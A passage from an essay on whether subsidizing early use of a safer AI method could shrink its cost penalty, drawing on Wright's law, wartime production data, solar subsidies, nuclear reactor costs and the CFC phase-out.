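Subsidizing early use of a safety-favoring method makes sense only if use itself lowers costs. In the earlier example, each doubling of use cut the cost by 20 percent, so ten extra doublings erased a tenfold cost penalty. If costs fall for other reasons, such as laboratory research or cheaper chips, a government could pay for all ten doublings and lower the method's cost very little.

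### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who later ran American aircraft production during the Second World War, observed that the cost of an airplane model fell steadily as a plant built more of them. Wright's law, also called the experience curve, is

c = c₀ × Z^−b

where c is the cost of the next unit, Z is cumulative production (often called experience), c₀ is the cost of the first unit and b measures how fast costs fall. Doubling Z multiplies the cost by 2^−b, so

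learning rate = 1 − 2^−b

If b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20 percent. Suppose the 1,000th airplane takes 10,000 hours to build. The 2,000th then takes 8,000 hours, the 4,000th takes 6,400 and the 8,000th takes about 5,100. Each further 20 percent reduction requires twice as much additional production as the last one, so the law seems to favor supporting young technologies.

### Separating experience from time

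Many products fit Wright's law well, but a good fit does not show that production caused the savings. Suppose that cumulative production grows 40 percent a year while cost falls 12 percent a year. Plotting cost against cumulative production gives a learning rate of 23 percent, while plotting it against time gives a fall of 12 percent a year. Both lines fit perfectly, as Sahal pointed out in 1979, because cumulative production and time rise together. But they have different implications for policy. If a government doubled cumulative production overnight, Wright's law would predict a further 23 percent fall in cost, while a trend based only on time would predict none.

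Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared the two approaches on 51 products. They fitted each to a few years of data, forecast the later years and checked the errors. The two did about equally well, because experience, measured as cumulative production, had grown at a nearly constant rate for most products. Cumulative production is a running total, so even large swings in yearly output barely change its growth rate.

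The two approaches give different forecasts when growth slows. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) forecasts that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if the past trend is extended in time, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible paths for the energy transition. Solar and wind cannot keep growing at their present rate for long, since at that rate they would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036.

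A further problem is that low prices raise demand, so production is partly a result of falling costs. The economist William Nordhaus put both problems into a small model in 2014, which Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, took as their starting point:

c = c₀ × Z^−b × e^−at

Q = Q₀ × c^−η × e^dt

Here Q is yearly production and t is time. Costs fall at rate a whatever anyone produces, demand grows at rate d whatever the price, and η is the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls 1 percent. If production grows exponentially, a researcher who plots cost against experience and ignores time will find the exponent

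fitted b = (a + bd)/(aη + d)

This equals the true b only if a is zero. Suppose a technology has no learning, so b is 0. Its cost falls 5 percent a year regardless of production, its demand grows 10 percent a year regardless of price, and η is 1. Production then grows 15 percent a year and the fitted exponent is 1/3. That implies a learning rate of 21 percent, close to Wright's figure for airplanes, even though using the technology does nothing to make it cheaper. If the true learning rate were 7 percent and the other values stayed the same, the fitted rate would be 24 percent.

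Nordhaus was concerned that economists build such curves into the models they use to plan climate policy. These models select the cheapest mix of technologies over several decades, so they favor any technology whose learning rate is overestimated. They also count price falls that would have happened anyway as results of early purchases. In Nordhaus's data, adding a time trend changed some estimates more than tenfold and often produced impossible values.

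### American production in the Second World War

To separate the effect of experience from the effect of time, researchers need a case in which production changed for reasons unrelated to cost and did not grow smoothly. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found one in American war production. Defense spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and American factories made about two thirds of the equipment that the two sides used. Events on the battlefield determined what the armed forces ordered, and a War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Price was among the official criteria for awarding contracts in 1940, but by March 1942 the only remaining criteria were fast delivery, saving the best factories for the hardest products, and choosing firms that needed little new machinery.

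Output also rose and then fell. Ford began making its M-20 armored car in May 1943 and reached a peak of 400 a month that September, but production had dropped sharply by the following spring. Cumulative production therefore doubled quickly at first and slowly later. If costs depend on experience rather than the passage of time, they should fall fastest in the early months. Ford's working hours per car kept falling after output peaked and followed Wright's law closely.

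Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of data. The first has 152 monthly series on the hours of work needed per unit, mostly for aircraft but also for ships and Ford's vehicles and engines. The second has an early and a late cost for each of 523 products, which one of them partly compiled from a formerly secret handbook in the National Archives. The third has 10 indices of the prices in War Department contracts. In each set, they estimated

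change in log c = −a − b × (change in log Z)

where a is the monthly fall in cost that has nothing to do with the product's own experience.

| Data | Learning rate if time is ignored | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the cost fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per unit, 152 series | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 indices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

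They conclude that experience and time contributed about equally. This is good evidence that buying more of a product can make it cheaper, and that experience curves exaggerate the effect. The effect varied widely, though, and experience made little difference for some products. The main contract-price estimate also leaves out a supply branch that bought clothing and other ordinary goods, because its prices rose.

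The contract-price result is also the weakest. When Lafond and colleagues let each index have its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original value. The working-hours result held up under the same test. Lafond and colleagues also had to guess how much of each product American factories had made before the war. For aircraft, they assumed a fifth of wartime output, since the country had built about 60,000 airplanes before the war and 300,000 during it. Other guesses often increased the share attributed to time, but no plausible one raised it above about 70 percent.

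"Experience" in this study includes anything that grew with a product's output, such as new machinery or research on how to make it. An earlier study of the Liberty cargo ships found that new equipment accounted for much of what had looked like workers learning on the job. Another study, of a chemical company, found that a product's costs fell most reliably with production when the company had run research projects on that product. A government might therefore get the same savings by paying for the machinery or the research directly.

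Wartime factories also made fixed designs in huge numbers. Boeing's B-17 bomber changed little after the first 134 of almost 7,000 had left the factory. Solar panels and AI systems change much more, so the wartime estimates may not apply to them.

Even modest changes in the learning rate greatly affect how much use a safer AI method needs to erase a tenfold penalty. At a learning rate of 20 percent, it needs about 1,300 times its initial use. At the 14 percent that Lafond and colleagues found for working hours, it needs about 40,000 times, and at the 7 percent for contract prices, nearly 3 billion times. These figures assume that the dominant method does not improve.

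### Who learns, and which costs fall

Building one version of a technology may make another version cheaper too, or each may get cheaper only as more of it is built. Cost forecasts depend heavily on which a researcher assumes. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) examines electrolyzers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The older alkaline type uses cheap materials such as nickel, while the newer PEM (proton exchange membrane) type needs platinum and iridium. The world has about 24 gigawatts of electrolyzers, of which only about 1 gigawatt is PEM.

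Assuming a learning rate of 20 percent, Atouife and Jenkins calculate that halving the cost of the core of a PEM machine, from $600 to $300 per kilowatt, requires about 8.6 times as much cumulative production. If PEM costs fall only with PEM production, the industry must reach about 9 gigawatts and spend $3 billion. If costs fall with the combined production of both types, the industry starts from 24 gigawatts and must spend $60 billion.

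In their scenario, where the industry builds equal amounts of each type in China and the West, PEM eventually becomes cheaper than Western alkaline machines if improvements to one type don't help the other. If every improvement helps both, PEM stays more expensive. Improvements that a safer AI method shares with the dominant one leave the penalty unchanged, as cheaper chips do. The safer method therefore needs improvements of its own, and these may not come unless somebody uses it. Atouife and Jenkins argue similarly that if nobody bought PEM machines, nobody would build factories for them, and that it is hard to see how alkaline sales would make them cheap.

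Learning may also stay within a country. Designing, approving and building a hydrogen plant depends on local workers and rules, so American experience may not help a builder in Germany. If learning were fully local and cut costs by 10 percent with each doubling of installed capacity, the United States would have to install 54 gigawatts and spend $64 billion to bring the costs outside the core down to $1,000 per kilowatt. If learning were global, the world would have to install 189 gigawatts for $224 billion, but the United States would benefit from what others built. Atouife and Jenkins chose these assumptions to compare the cases and do not claim to know which is right.

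Baumgärtner and Farmer have evidence from solar and wind farms. The cost of installing solar panels, including cables, labor and permits, differs widely between countries, but the gap between a country's cost and the world average shrinks by about 15 percent a year. They suggest that countries learn from one another within a few years. That is plausible, although falling trade barriers or cheaper equipment could also bring costs together.

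Baumgärtner and Farmer also find that components of the same technology can become cheaper at very different rates. Solar panels and their installation have each become about 12 percent cheaper every year. Wind turbines have become about 4 percent cheaper a year, but installing them has not become cheaper, possibly because manufacturers saved money by making turbines larger and therefore harder to put up. For this reason, they expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour.

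Coal power has a similar floor. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, traced American costs from 1882 to 2006. Power plants went from turning less than 3 percent of coal's energy into electricity to about a third, and building them became cheaper until 1970. Construction costs then rose for two decades, partly because of pollution controls. Meanwhile the price of coal went up and down without any lasting trend, so even steadily cheaper plants would eventually leave coal as the main cost. (Nuclear reactors have become more expensive in many countries as builders gained experience.)

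If part of a safer AI method's cost is expert labor, that labor could limit how far the cost falls, as coal does. Suppose a method costs $100 per task, of which $80 is computing that gets 20 percent cheaper with each doubling of use and $20 is a specialist's time. The first doubling cuts the total by 16 percent, but the tenth cuts it by only 7 percent, and the total never falls below $20 unless developers automate the specialist's work. A learning rate measured early on would therefore overstate later savings.

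### What counts as experience for an AI method

An aircraft plant needs metal and labor for every airplane, but an AI company can copy a finished network at almost no cost, so cumulative production means little for AI. Any savings from experience would have to come from training the next system to a given standard at lower cost, or from producing each answer at lower cost. Different kinds of experience affect these two costs.

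Training runs are the closest equivalent to airplanes built in a factory. Engineers who have completed many runs know how to choose settings and recover from failures, and this knowledge may be specific to one method. But it is unclear how to count runs. Engineers might learn more about a method from a thousand small runs than from one large one, or they might miss problems that appear only at scale. Measuring experience by total compute instead would give the large run nearly all the weight.

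Users give developers money, examples and complaints. A hospital that uses a readable model will discover which explanations its doctors misunderstand, and the developer can fix those explanations. However, a list of medical questions that a system got wrong is just as useful for improving an opaque network as a readable one.

Software tools and trained engineers accumulate too. Programmers write code that makes a method run fast on existing chips, and once they publish it, everyone who uses the method saves money, which resembles global learning. If a company keeps its code secret, the process is closer to local learning, and other companies benefit only when its engineers change jobs. A funder who wants the penalty to fall across the industry could require recipients to publish their code and failed experiments. Publication would also help developers of the dominant method wherever the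 lessons apply to it.

The effect would be difficult to measure even with perfect records because, as with solar panels, several trends rise together. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year. Epoch AI reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, and Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the share of people who use AI nearly every day has more than doubled. Research spending has also risen.

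### The falling price of AI

The price of AI has fallen. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on each of five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

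The price falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold after two years. One reason may be that companies charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. If so, some of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins instead of lower costs. Epoch AI earlier estimated a fall of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score.

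Buyers may have saved less than these numbers suggest. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an index from about 21,000 posted prices, adjusted for model quality. In the September 2026 version, the index fell by about half each year. It tracks the prices of models on sale, while Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest model that reaches a given score, which probably explains part of the difference. Zhu found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, because newer models write much longer reasoning and use more computing per task.

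Most of the 13-fold fall seems to have causes other than experience. If experience explained all of it, the learning rate would be 72 percent when experience is measured by cumulative training compute, which grows 4.1-fold a year. It would be 92 percent when experience is measured by the number of users, if that number doubles each year. Both rates are far above the 4 to 14 percent from the war. Because the rate depends so much on how experience is measured, neither figure would help a government decide how much use to pay for.

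Chip performance per dollar rises 49 percent a year, which accounts for some of the price fall but leaves a nearly ninefold yearly fall to explain. The 49 percent figure may understate hardware's part, since Epoch AI finds that the capacity to run agents has grown 1.8 times as fast as raw compute. If the capacity each dollar buys has also outpaced raw compute by that much, hardware would account for nearly 40 percent of the price fall on a logarithmic scale, rather than about 16 percent. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a smaller price fall, of 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and attributes it to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms, without naming use as a separate cause.

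Nobody has separated the effect of use on AI costs from the effects of research and hardware. Use probably helps lower costs, since revenue pays for research and engineers learn from running systems for customers. But no study shows that paying to add a million users would lower the cost of an AI method more than spending the same money on research. Answering this would take a large change in the use of one method for reasons unrelated to its price, like the changes the war caused. A funder could create a small version by paying for a safer method in some randomly chosen hospitals. Separate teams with equal research budgets would serve each group of hospitals, and the funder would check whether costs fell faster for the teams with more users.

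Until then, a safer method's prospects depend mostly on how much of the general fall in prices it shares. If it shares the whole fall, a method that costs ten times as much to run as the dominant one will cost what the dominant one did 11 months earlier, a price many buyers were willing to pay. If it benefits only from better chips, its running costs will fall by a third each year while the dominant method's fall by more than 90 percent, and within a year it will go from 10 times as expensive to nearly 90 times.

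## How much of solar power's price fall was due to policy

Making a solar panel cost about $29 per watt of capacity in 1980 and about $1 by 2012, in 2015 dollars. Governments subsidized solar power throughout those years, but research advanced and factories grew at the same time, so panels might have become much cheaper anyway. Several teams of economists and engineers have tried to estimate how much of the fall the subsidies caused.

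### From satellites to Chinese factories

Gregory Nemet, who studies energy policy at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tells the history in *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*. An American corporate laboratory produced the first commercially usable cell in 1954, and satellites soon carried such cells because few other power sources could run for years in orbit. In the 1970s, the American government funded a large research program and bought panels itself. In the 1980s, Japanese electronics companies sold small cells for products such as calculators. Japan began subsidizing rooftop panels in 1994 with a rebate that shrank over time, and the cost of an installation fell by more than 65 percent over the next decade, according to MacroPolo (2021). Germany's feed-in tariff of 2000 quadrupled the market, and German companies developed machines that automated panel production. Chinese companies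 then built far larger factories. On the blog Econbrowser, Nemet also credits early buyers willing to pay high prices, and installers who learned from their own work and from their competitors'.

Nobody seems to have planned this sequence. Nahm (2023), in *How Solar Developed from the Bottom-Up in China*, writes that Chinese local governments supported solar factories mainly for growth and jobs. Until 2009 the central government offered no subsidy for using the panels in China, so manufacturers exported more than 90 percent of them, mostly to European countries that did subsidize solar power. When those countries cut their support after the financial crisis, China created a market at home to save its manufacturers from bankruptcy. It began lowering the new subsidies in 2015 and still reached its 2020 installation target three years early. Nahm's account gives some reason to doubt Nemet's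 view that other countries can deliberately repeat what worked for solar, since China's central government was mostly reacting to problems local officials had created.

Solar power supplied about 7 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 and nearly 9 percent in the first half of 2025. Electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so solar power supplied about 1.5 percent of all energy in 2024. Some statisticians instead count the fuel a power plant would have burned to make the same electricity, which roughly doubles that share. Solar power is good evidence about how a substitute becomes cheap, but it has not yet replaced much fossil fuel.

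### Which changes made panels cheaper

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, divided the cost of a panel into its parts:

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) / (watts per panel × yield)

Yield is the share of panels made without defects. Factory costs include labor, electricity and equipment. The paper assumes that these costs per panel fall by 17 percent whenever a factory doubles in size.

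Kavlak and colleagues compare the changes on a logarithmic scale because the factors that determine cost per watt are multiplied together. Halving a panel's cost and doubling its power would therefore count equally, since each halves the cost per watt.

| Change | Share of the cost fall, 1980–2001 | Share of the cost fall, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient panels | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% |
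| Cheaper silicon | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon for a given area | 15% | 8% |
| Larger wafers (the slices of silicon in each cell) | 11% | 16% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% |
| Fewer defects | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in factory costs | −5% | 4% |

Kavlak and colleagues attribute the improvements in efficiency, silicon use and wafer size to research. Together, these improvements account for half of the fall in price before 2001 and a little over a third afterwards. Factory size mattered more in the later period because factories grew so much. A typical factory could make 1 megawatt of panels a year in 1980, 13 in 2001 and 1,000 in 2012.

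These shares depend heavily on the cost equation. An earlier study by Nemet attributed 46 percent of the fall from 1980 to 2001 to larger factories, compared with 8 percent here, partly because Nemet assumed that larger factories reduce every cost, including materials. Some of the fall came from outside the solar industry. Before 2000, chipmakers used more than 80 percent of the world's purified silicon, and panel makers relied on wafers that chipmakers had rejected. Solar policy probably contributed little to the savings from cheaper silicon in those years.

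Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies that enlarged the market, such as feed-in tariffs, were responsible for most of the fall in price. They credit these policies with all the savings from larger factories and production experience, and with half of the savings from research. This method treats every sale as a result of policy, but the makers of satellites and calculators would have bought cells anyway. We can't tell from the engineering data how many sales depended on subsidies.

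### What subsidies for buyers did

In *Demanding Innovation*, Gerarden (2022) estimated policy's contribution with a model of 15 manufacturers that held about 70 percent of the market for conventional panels between 2010 and 2015. Each quarter, every manufacturer decides how many panels to sell in Germany, Japan, the United States and the rest of the world, and whether to invest about $109 million in making its panels more efficient. More efficient panels need less material per watt, so the investment is worthwhile if the manufacturer expects to sell enough of them. Gerarden used sales data to estimate how buyers respond to prices and subsidies, then removed the subsidies from the model.

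Without subsidies to buyers, they would have installed 51 percent fewer panels even if production costs had still fallen as they did. But with fewer sales, companies would also have invested less in cutting costs. When the model includes this effect, installations are 78 percent lower and prices fall only about a third as far. On that estimate, the subsidies caused about two thirds of the price fall in those six years.

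The 51 percent figure is the more reliable of the two and fits earlier studies of smaller markets, though it assumes that buyers never postpone a purchase because they expect prices to fall. The 78 percent figure depends on a much bigger assumption. Gerarden could observe only one kind of innovation, the improvement in efficiency, which explains between 3 and 32 percent of the fall in production costs. He assumed that subsidies had sped up all other savings in the same proportion, which he called "somewhat speculative". Taking innovation into account raises the estimated economic benefit of subsidies by 4 percent if they affected only efficiency, but more than doubles it under the broader assumption. The study is strong evidence that subsidies increased panel sales, but it leaves open how much they lowered costs.

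Much of the benefit of Germany's solar subsidies went to other countries. Gerarden estimates that the subsidies led manufacturers to innovate more, and that 86 percent of the extra panels installed as a result were outside Germany. If a government paid for a safer AI method and the developers published their work, other countries would probably get much of the benefit too. That would suit anyone who wants the method to spread, but it gives each government a reason to let another one pay.

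### What China's subsidies did

Chinese cities set many of their own industrial policies, so researchers can compare cities that subsidized solar power with cities that did not. In *Ray of Hope?* (2025), Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues read every Chinese solar regulation they could find and identified 78 city subsidies. By 2020, 43 of the country's 358 cities had adopted at least one. They compared each group of subsidizing cities with a weighted average of cities that never subsidized solar power, choosing the weights so that, on average, the two groups had developed in the same way before the subsidies began.

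After a city introduced subsidies, its solar companies filed 64 percent more patents, a rise from 13.1 to 21.5 a year for an average city. Revenue, exports and the number of companies also grew. This is better evidence than a national trend, because all the cities experienced the same fall in world prices. However, the comparison is valid only if the subsidized cities would otherwise have continued to develop like the others, and the first cities, which started in 2007, were matched using only three earlier years of data.

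Subsidies for manufacturing had a large effect on patenting, and adding subsidies for research had an even larger one. Subsidies for installing panels had no clear effect. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gerarden, because panels are easy to ship. A city that pays residents to install them creates sales for factories all over China, and comparing cities can't reveal a benefit that they all share.

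To estimate the national effect, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues built a model in which cities trade solar components and companies learn from one another's inventions. In the model, solar prices fall 50 percent between 2006 and 2020 with the local subsidies and 25 percent without them. In a 2026 summary, they wrote that the policies explain about half of the worldwide price fall since 2004.

That is half of the fall in the model, but the actual price fell much further, by 91 percent between 2004 and 2019. The subsidies make solar components a third cheaper in the model, which on a logarithmic scale is only about a sixth of the actual fall. Policy may still have caused much of the remainder. When the model removes Chinese subsidies, it keeps the growth in foreign demand, part of which European subsidies had created. The estimate also leaves out price falls before 2004, by which time panels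 had already lost most of their original cost.

The finding that research subsidies work best also comes from the model, because every city that offered them subsidized manufacturing too. The model estimates that each dollar cities spent produced $1.65 in benefits for China, excluding climate benefits, and would have produced $5.24 if they had spent the same total mainly on research. This advantage depends on how much companies learn from one another. When Banares-Sanchez and colleagues halved that effect, the research-heavy plan raised consumers' welfare by 27 percent instead of 52 percent, though the actual subsidies still raised it by only 13 percent. For a safer AI method, this suggests paying for research before paying people to use it. But the solar industry already had foreign customers when the Chinese subsidies began, and a new AI method might not have any.

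For AI, it matters even more whether the gains last after the subsidies end. The rise in patenting continued for at least 13 years after a city introduced its first subsidy, but most of the cities still had one in 2020, and the legal records often do not show when a subsidy ended. The study therefore cannot test whether companies would have kept patenting more without subsidies. More encouragingly, installations in China kept growing after 2015 as the central government reduced its payments, although this evidence lacks a comparison group.

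Chinese support may also have discouraged inventors elsewhere. *The Power of Industrial Policy* (Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz, 2025) studied more than 5,000 companies with solar patents. It used patents to judge where each company sold its products, and considered a company more exposed to Chinese competition if Chinese solar companies filed in the same countries. From 2013 onward, the more exposed companies outside China filed fewer solar patents than the less exposed ones. The gap also appears in 2009, which is probably too early for subsidies that began in 2007 to have changed much research. With controls for conditions in each company's home country, the 2009 gap disappears and a gap from 2015 onward remains.

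Their draft is preliminary, and they think other causes, such as cheap shale gas, also reduced solar research. Still, the direction of the result is plausible, since low prices leave foreign companies with less profit to spend on research. They also built a model in which subsidies make solar power cheaper at first but can slow its later progress if the subsidies shift research to a country that is less good at it. A government that backed one safer AI method very heavily could likewise drive out developers of other safer methods, including better ones.

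### Whether AI methods share solar's advantages

Solar power was also a favorable technology to subsidize. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues warn that China's success may not carry over to every industry, because solar power was young and offered more opportunities for learning than a mature industry such as shipbuilding. Safer AI methods are also young, but they have solar's other advantages only in part.

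Solar cells work at any size. Nemet notes that the largest installations are a billion times larger than the smallest. A solar power station is mostly many copies of a panel that could go on a roof, so a manufacturer that learned to make a better small panel also improved power stations. AI developers can also start small, but a large network is not a collection of small ones. A safer method could fall behind as networks get larger, as the LSTM did, even after its developers had sold thousands of small systems.

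Solar power also had customers who would pay a high price long before it could compete with coal. Satellites were the first market, followed by a series of larger ones, each willing to pay somewhat less than the one before. Some buyers of AI, such as hospitals, may likewise be willing to pay extra for a safer method. So may American lenders, which must tell rejected loan applicants the reason. These are mostly narrow tasks, though, and it is unclear which larger market would come next. Satellite builders also bought solar cells because nothing else did the job as well, not because the energy was clean. A safer AI method would similarly need a job that it does better than the dominant method.

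No safer AI method has had anything like solar power's decades of subsidy. That support lasted from the 1970s into the 2010s, with China taking over when European governments cut back. Developers of a safer AI method probably could not wait that long, even if someone offered to fund them. Solar's main rival, coal power, was changing slowly, but the dominant AI method is getting cheaper so fast that a safer one must improve quickly just to avoid falling further behind.

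Finally, solar power's product is nearly interchangeable with its rivals'. Electricity from a solar panel runs the same appliances as electricity from coal, at least while the sun shines, and the panels come in standard sizes. Once solar power was cheap, buyers had to change little else to use it. AI customers can often switch their software from one model to another quickly, but the models' answers differ in quality. A buyer can make up for solar panels that are half as efficient by installing twice as many, but a customer whose AI model can't solve a problem usually can't fix that by buying a second copy. The developer would have to train a better model, and a safety penalty makes that more expensive.

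## Reactors, refrigerants, programming languages and AI machines

Solar power is only one case, and people cite it because it succeeded. Nuclear reactors, substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals, safer programming languages and the specialized AI computers of the 1980s also had early backers, with very different results. Their histories differ in who paid, how far the favored technology was behind its rivals, and whether a law barred those rivals.

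### How a submarine engine became the standard reactor

In the 1950s, engineers tried many kinds of reactor. Britain and France cooled theirs with gas, Canada used heavy water, and the United States came to prefer ordinary water, known as light water. The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990) that light water won because the US Navy, which wanted a compact engine for submarines, paid to develop a light-water one. It first powered the *Nautilus* in 1955. When the American government then wanted a civilian power plant quickly, light water was the design its engineers knew best. The first full-scale American plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, grew out of a canceled reactor for an aircraft carrier. Manufacturers sold some of the next plants at a loss under fixed-price contracts, and every sale gave engineers more experience with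 light water.

In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, but most reactors now under construction are light-water reactors. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International shares Cowan's view that the reasons were largely not technological.

Cowan could not show that another design would have done better, because nobody built the others in comparable numbers. Britain came closest to testing this. It kept gas cooling for its next generation of reactors, and the first plant it ordered, Dungeness B, took 18 years, from 1965 to 1983, to produce any electricity. One badly run project is weak evidence that light water had merits of its own.

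The Navy picked the light-water reactor for its size, but the choice also affected safety. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, and if a light-water reactor loses its cooling water, the fuel can melt. Cooling systems that can work in a damaged plant have to be added to the design, and the Institute for Progress, an American policy group, explains in *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) that they add heavily to construction costs.

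### Why building more reactors did not make them cheap

Early backing gave light-water reactors a lasting lead over other designs, but it did not lead to falling costs like those of solar power. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, examined 107 American plants and found that the cost of a plant more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, a learning rate of −115 percent. An international guideline for estimating reactor costs assumes that they fall 6 percent with each doubling once a design is established. After three doublings, a plant would be 17 percent cheaper under that assumption but about ten times as expensive at the measured rate.

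An average could hide designs that did get cheaper, so they also looked at each of the four standard designs that Americans built most. The first plant was the cheapest in three designs and among the cheapest in the fourth. For one design, they found that indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72 percent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987.

Changing regulation explains part of this. The number of official guides to acceptable reactor design grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to the Institute for Progress, and many changes applied to plants already under construction. Crews had to tear out finished work or wait for new drawings. In a 1980 study, construction workers lost or wasted nearly three quarters of their hours. Some of the new rules addressed real dangers. Designers had not considered earthquakes, for example, until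 a company proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault. People learned from experience with reactors what could go wrong, and acting on that knowledge made the next plant more expensive.

The −115 percent figure does not show that building plants caused the change, because regulation and wages rose over the same years. The experience curves for cheaper products do not establish causation either.

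Grubler's *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010) found that real costs rose substantially in France too, even though its central decisions, standard designs and stable rules seemed to give it every advantage. Escobar-Rangel and Lévêque's *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (2015) used newer figures from the French national auditor and found a smaller rise. It also found that costs fell when builders repeated a reactor of the same size and type, but that each move to a larger type cancelled the savings. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler's *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (2016) objects that the auditor's figures leave out €10 billion of engineering, labor and start-up costs. This omission would affect the size of the overall rise more than the comparison between similar reactors.

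South Korea is the best-known exception. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016), from the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that supports nuclear power, covers 349 reactors in seven countries, and only South Korea's costs fell continuously. The country skipped the experimental phase by importing large foreign reactors, and a single utility designs, builds and runs all its plants. Koomey and colleagues point out that the cost figures come from that utility and have not been independently audited. The figures also exclude interest, which is a large expense on a project that takes many years.

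China may now be a second exception. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, compiled public data on Chinese plants and found that construction costs have halved since 2000. They credit standard designs, domestic suppliers and steady policy. Their figures also exclude interest. But China builds reactors in nearly half the time that recent Western projects took, so including interest would probably strengthen the contrast.

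Koomey and colleagues attribute the difference between reactors and solar power to where the work happens. Factories make identical panels by the million, while crews assemble each reactor on site. The largest AI training runs resemble reactors in that there are few of them and developers change the design each time. A funder who hopes practice will shrink a safer method's penalty should probably pay for many similar runs of one stable design.

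### Whether the ozone treaty produced the substitutes

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use in 1928 as a safer replacement for poisonous or flammable refrigerants. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States and a few other countries soon banned them in most spray cans, where hand pumps worked as well, but refrigerators and air conditioners needed new chemicals. Manufacturers began looking for substitutes, then stopped around 1981 because they expected them to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation. So an expected cost increase well below the tenfold penalty in the earlier AI examples was enough to end the research.

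The Montreal Protocol of 1987 changed their calculation. It required rich countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by 1998, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Within a decade, production and use had fallen by more than 80 percent.

People disagree about whether the treaty or the substitutes came first. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news outlet, argues that the substitutes made the treaty possible. The American company DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had identified the chemical HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. By this account, DuPont supported regulation because it had a substitute to sell.

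*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) tested the question with patents and scientific articles. Dugoua listed the 14 molecules that experts had considered the best candidate substitutes and counted the patents and articles that mentioned them each year. The comparison group was 28 industrial pollutants that had similar uses and similar trends before 1987 but no connection with ozone. Between 1988 and 1992, the average substitute gained about 21 more patents a year than the comparison group, an increase of nearly 400 percent on a starting level of 5.4.

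That estimate counts a patent once for every molecule it mentions, and 40 percent of the patents mention more than one. Dugoua's other method compares the 14 substitutes, as a single group, with a weighted mix of pollutants. It gives increases of 135 percent for patents and 177 percent for articles, which are the safer figures to rely on.

Dugoua found that monthly patent counts for the substitutes climbed gradually, with no spike after the treaty. If companies had invented the substitutes earlier and kept them secret, they should have rushed to patent them before a competitor did, as soon as the treaty made them valuable. DuPont and its rival Allied did file a few influential patents within weeks, so they probably had a head start on some of the technology. But 87 percent of the companies that patented substitutes after 1987 had never done so before, and they filed 43 percent of the patents.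 Patents also rose for substitutes with purely industrial uses, so consumer anger over the ozone hole is not a good explanation either.

The two accounts can be reconciled. Chemists had known most of these molecules for decades, just as engineers had working solar cells long before they had cheap ones. But companies still had to test whether the chemicals were toxic, make them in bulk and redesign the equipment that used them. Patents on HFC-134a rose from about one a year before the treaty to about 30 a year. There is strong evidence that research grew because of the treaty and the national laws that followed it, and Dugoua knows of no government program that subsidized it. The companies paid for it and passed the cost on to customers, who had to switch.

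Dugoua also explains how a modest treaty could lead to a strict one. She argues that countries agreed to cuts they expected to become cheap, whereas economists had often described them as agreeing only to cuts that were already cheap. The first targets set off research, which lowered the expected cost of further cuts, and in 1990 and 1992 governments agreed to a complete phase-out that they had rejected in 1987. Similarly, a government could first require safer AI for a few uses where the penalty is small.

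AI companies would resist such a rule far more than the chemical companies did. DuPont made about half of America's CFCs in 1986, but CFCs brought in only 2.2 percent of its revenue, and it could expect to sell the substitutes to the same customers. The whole business of a company such as OpenAI depends on the dominant method.

Safety also proved hard to judge in advance, as Nielsen would expect. HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut their use as well.

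### Ada, Rust and the cost of switching

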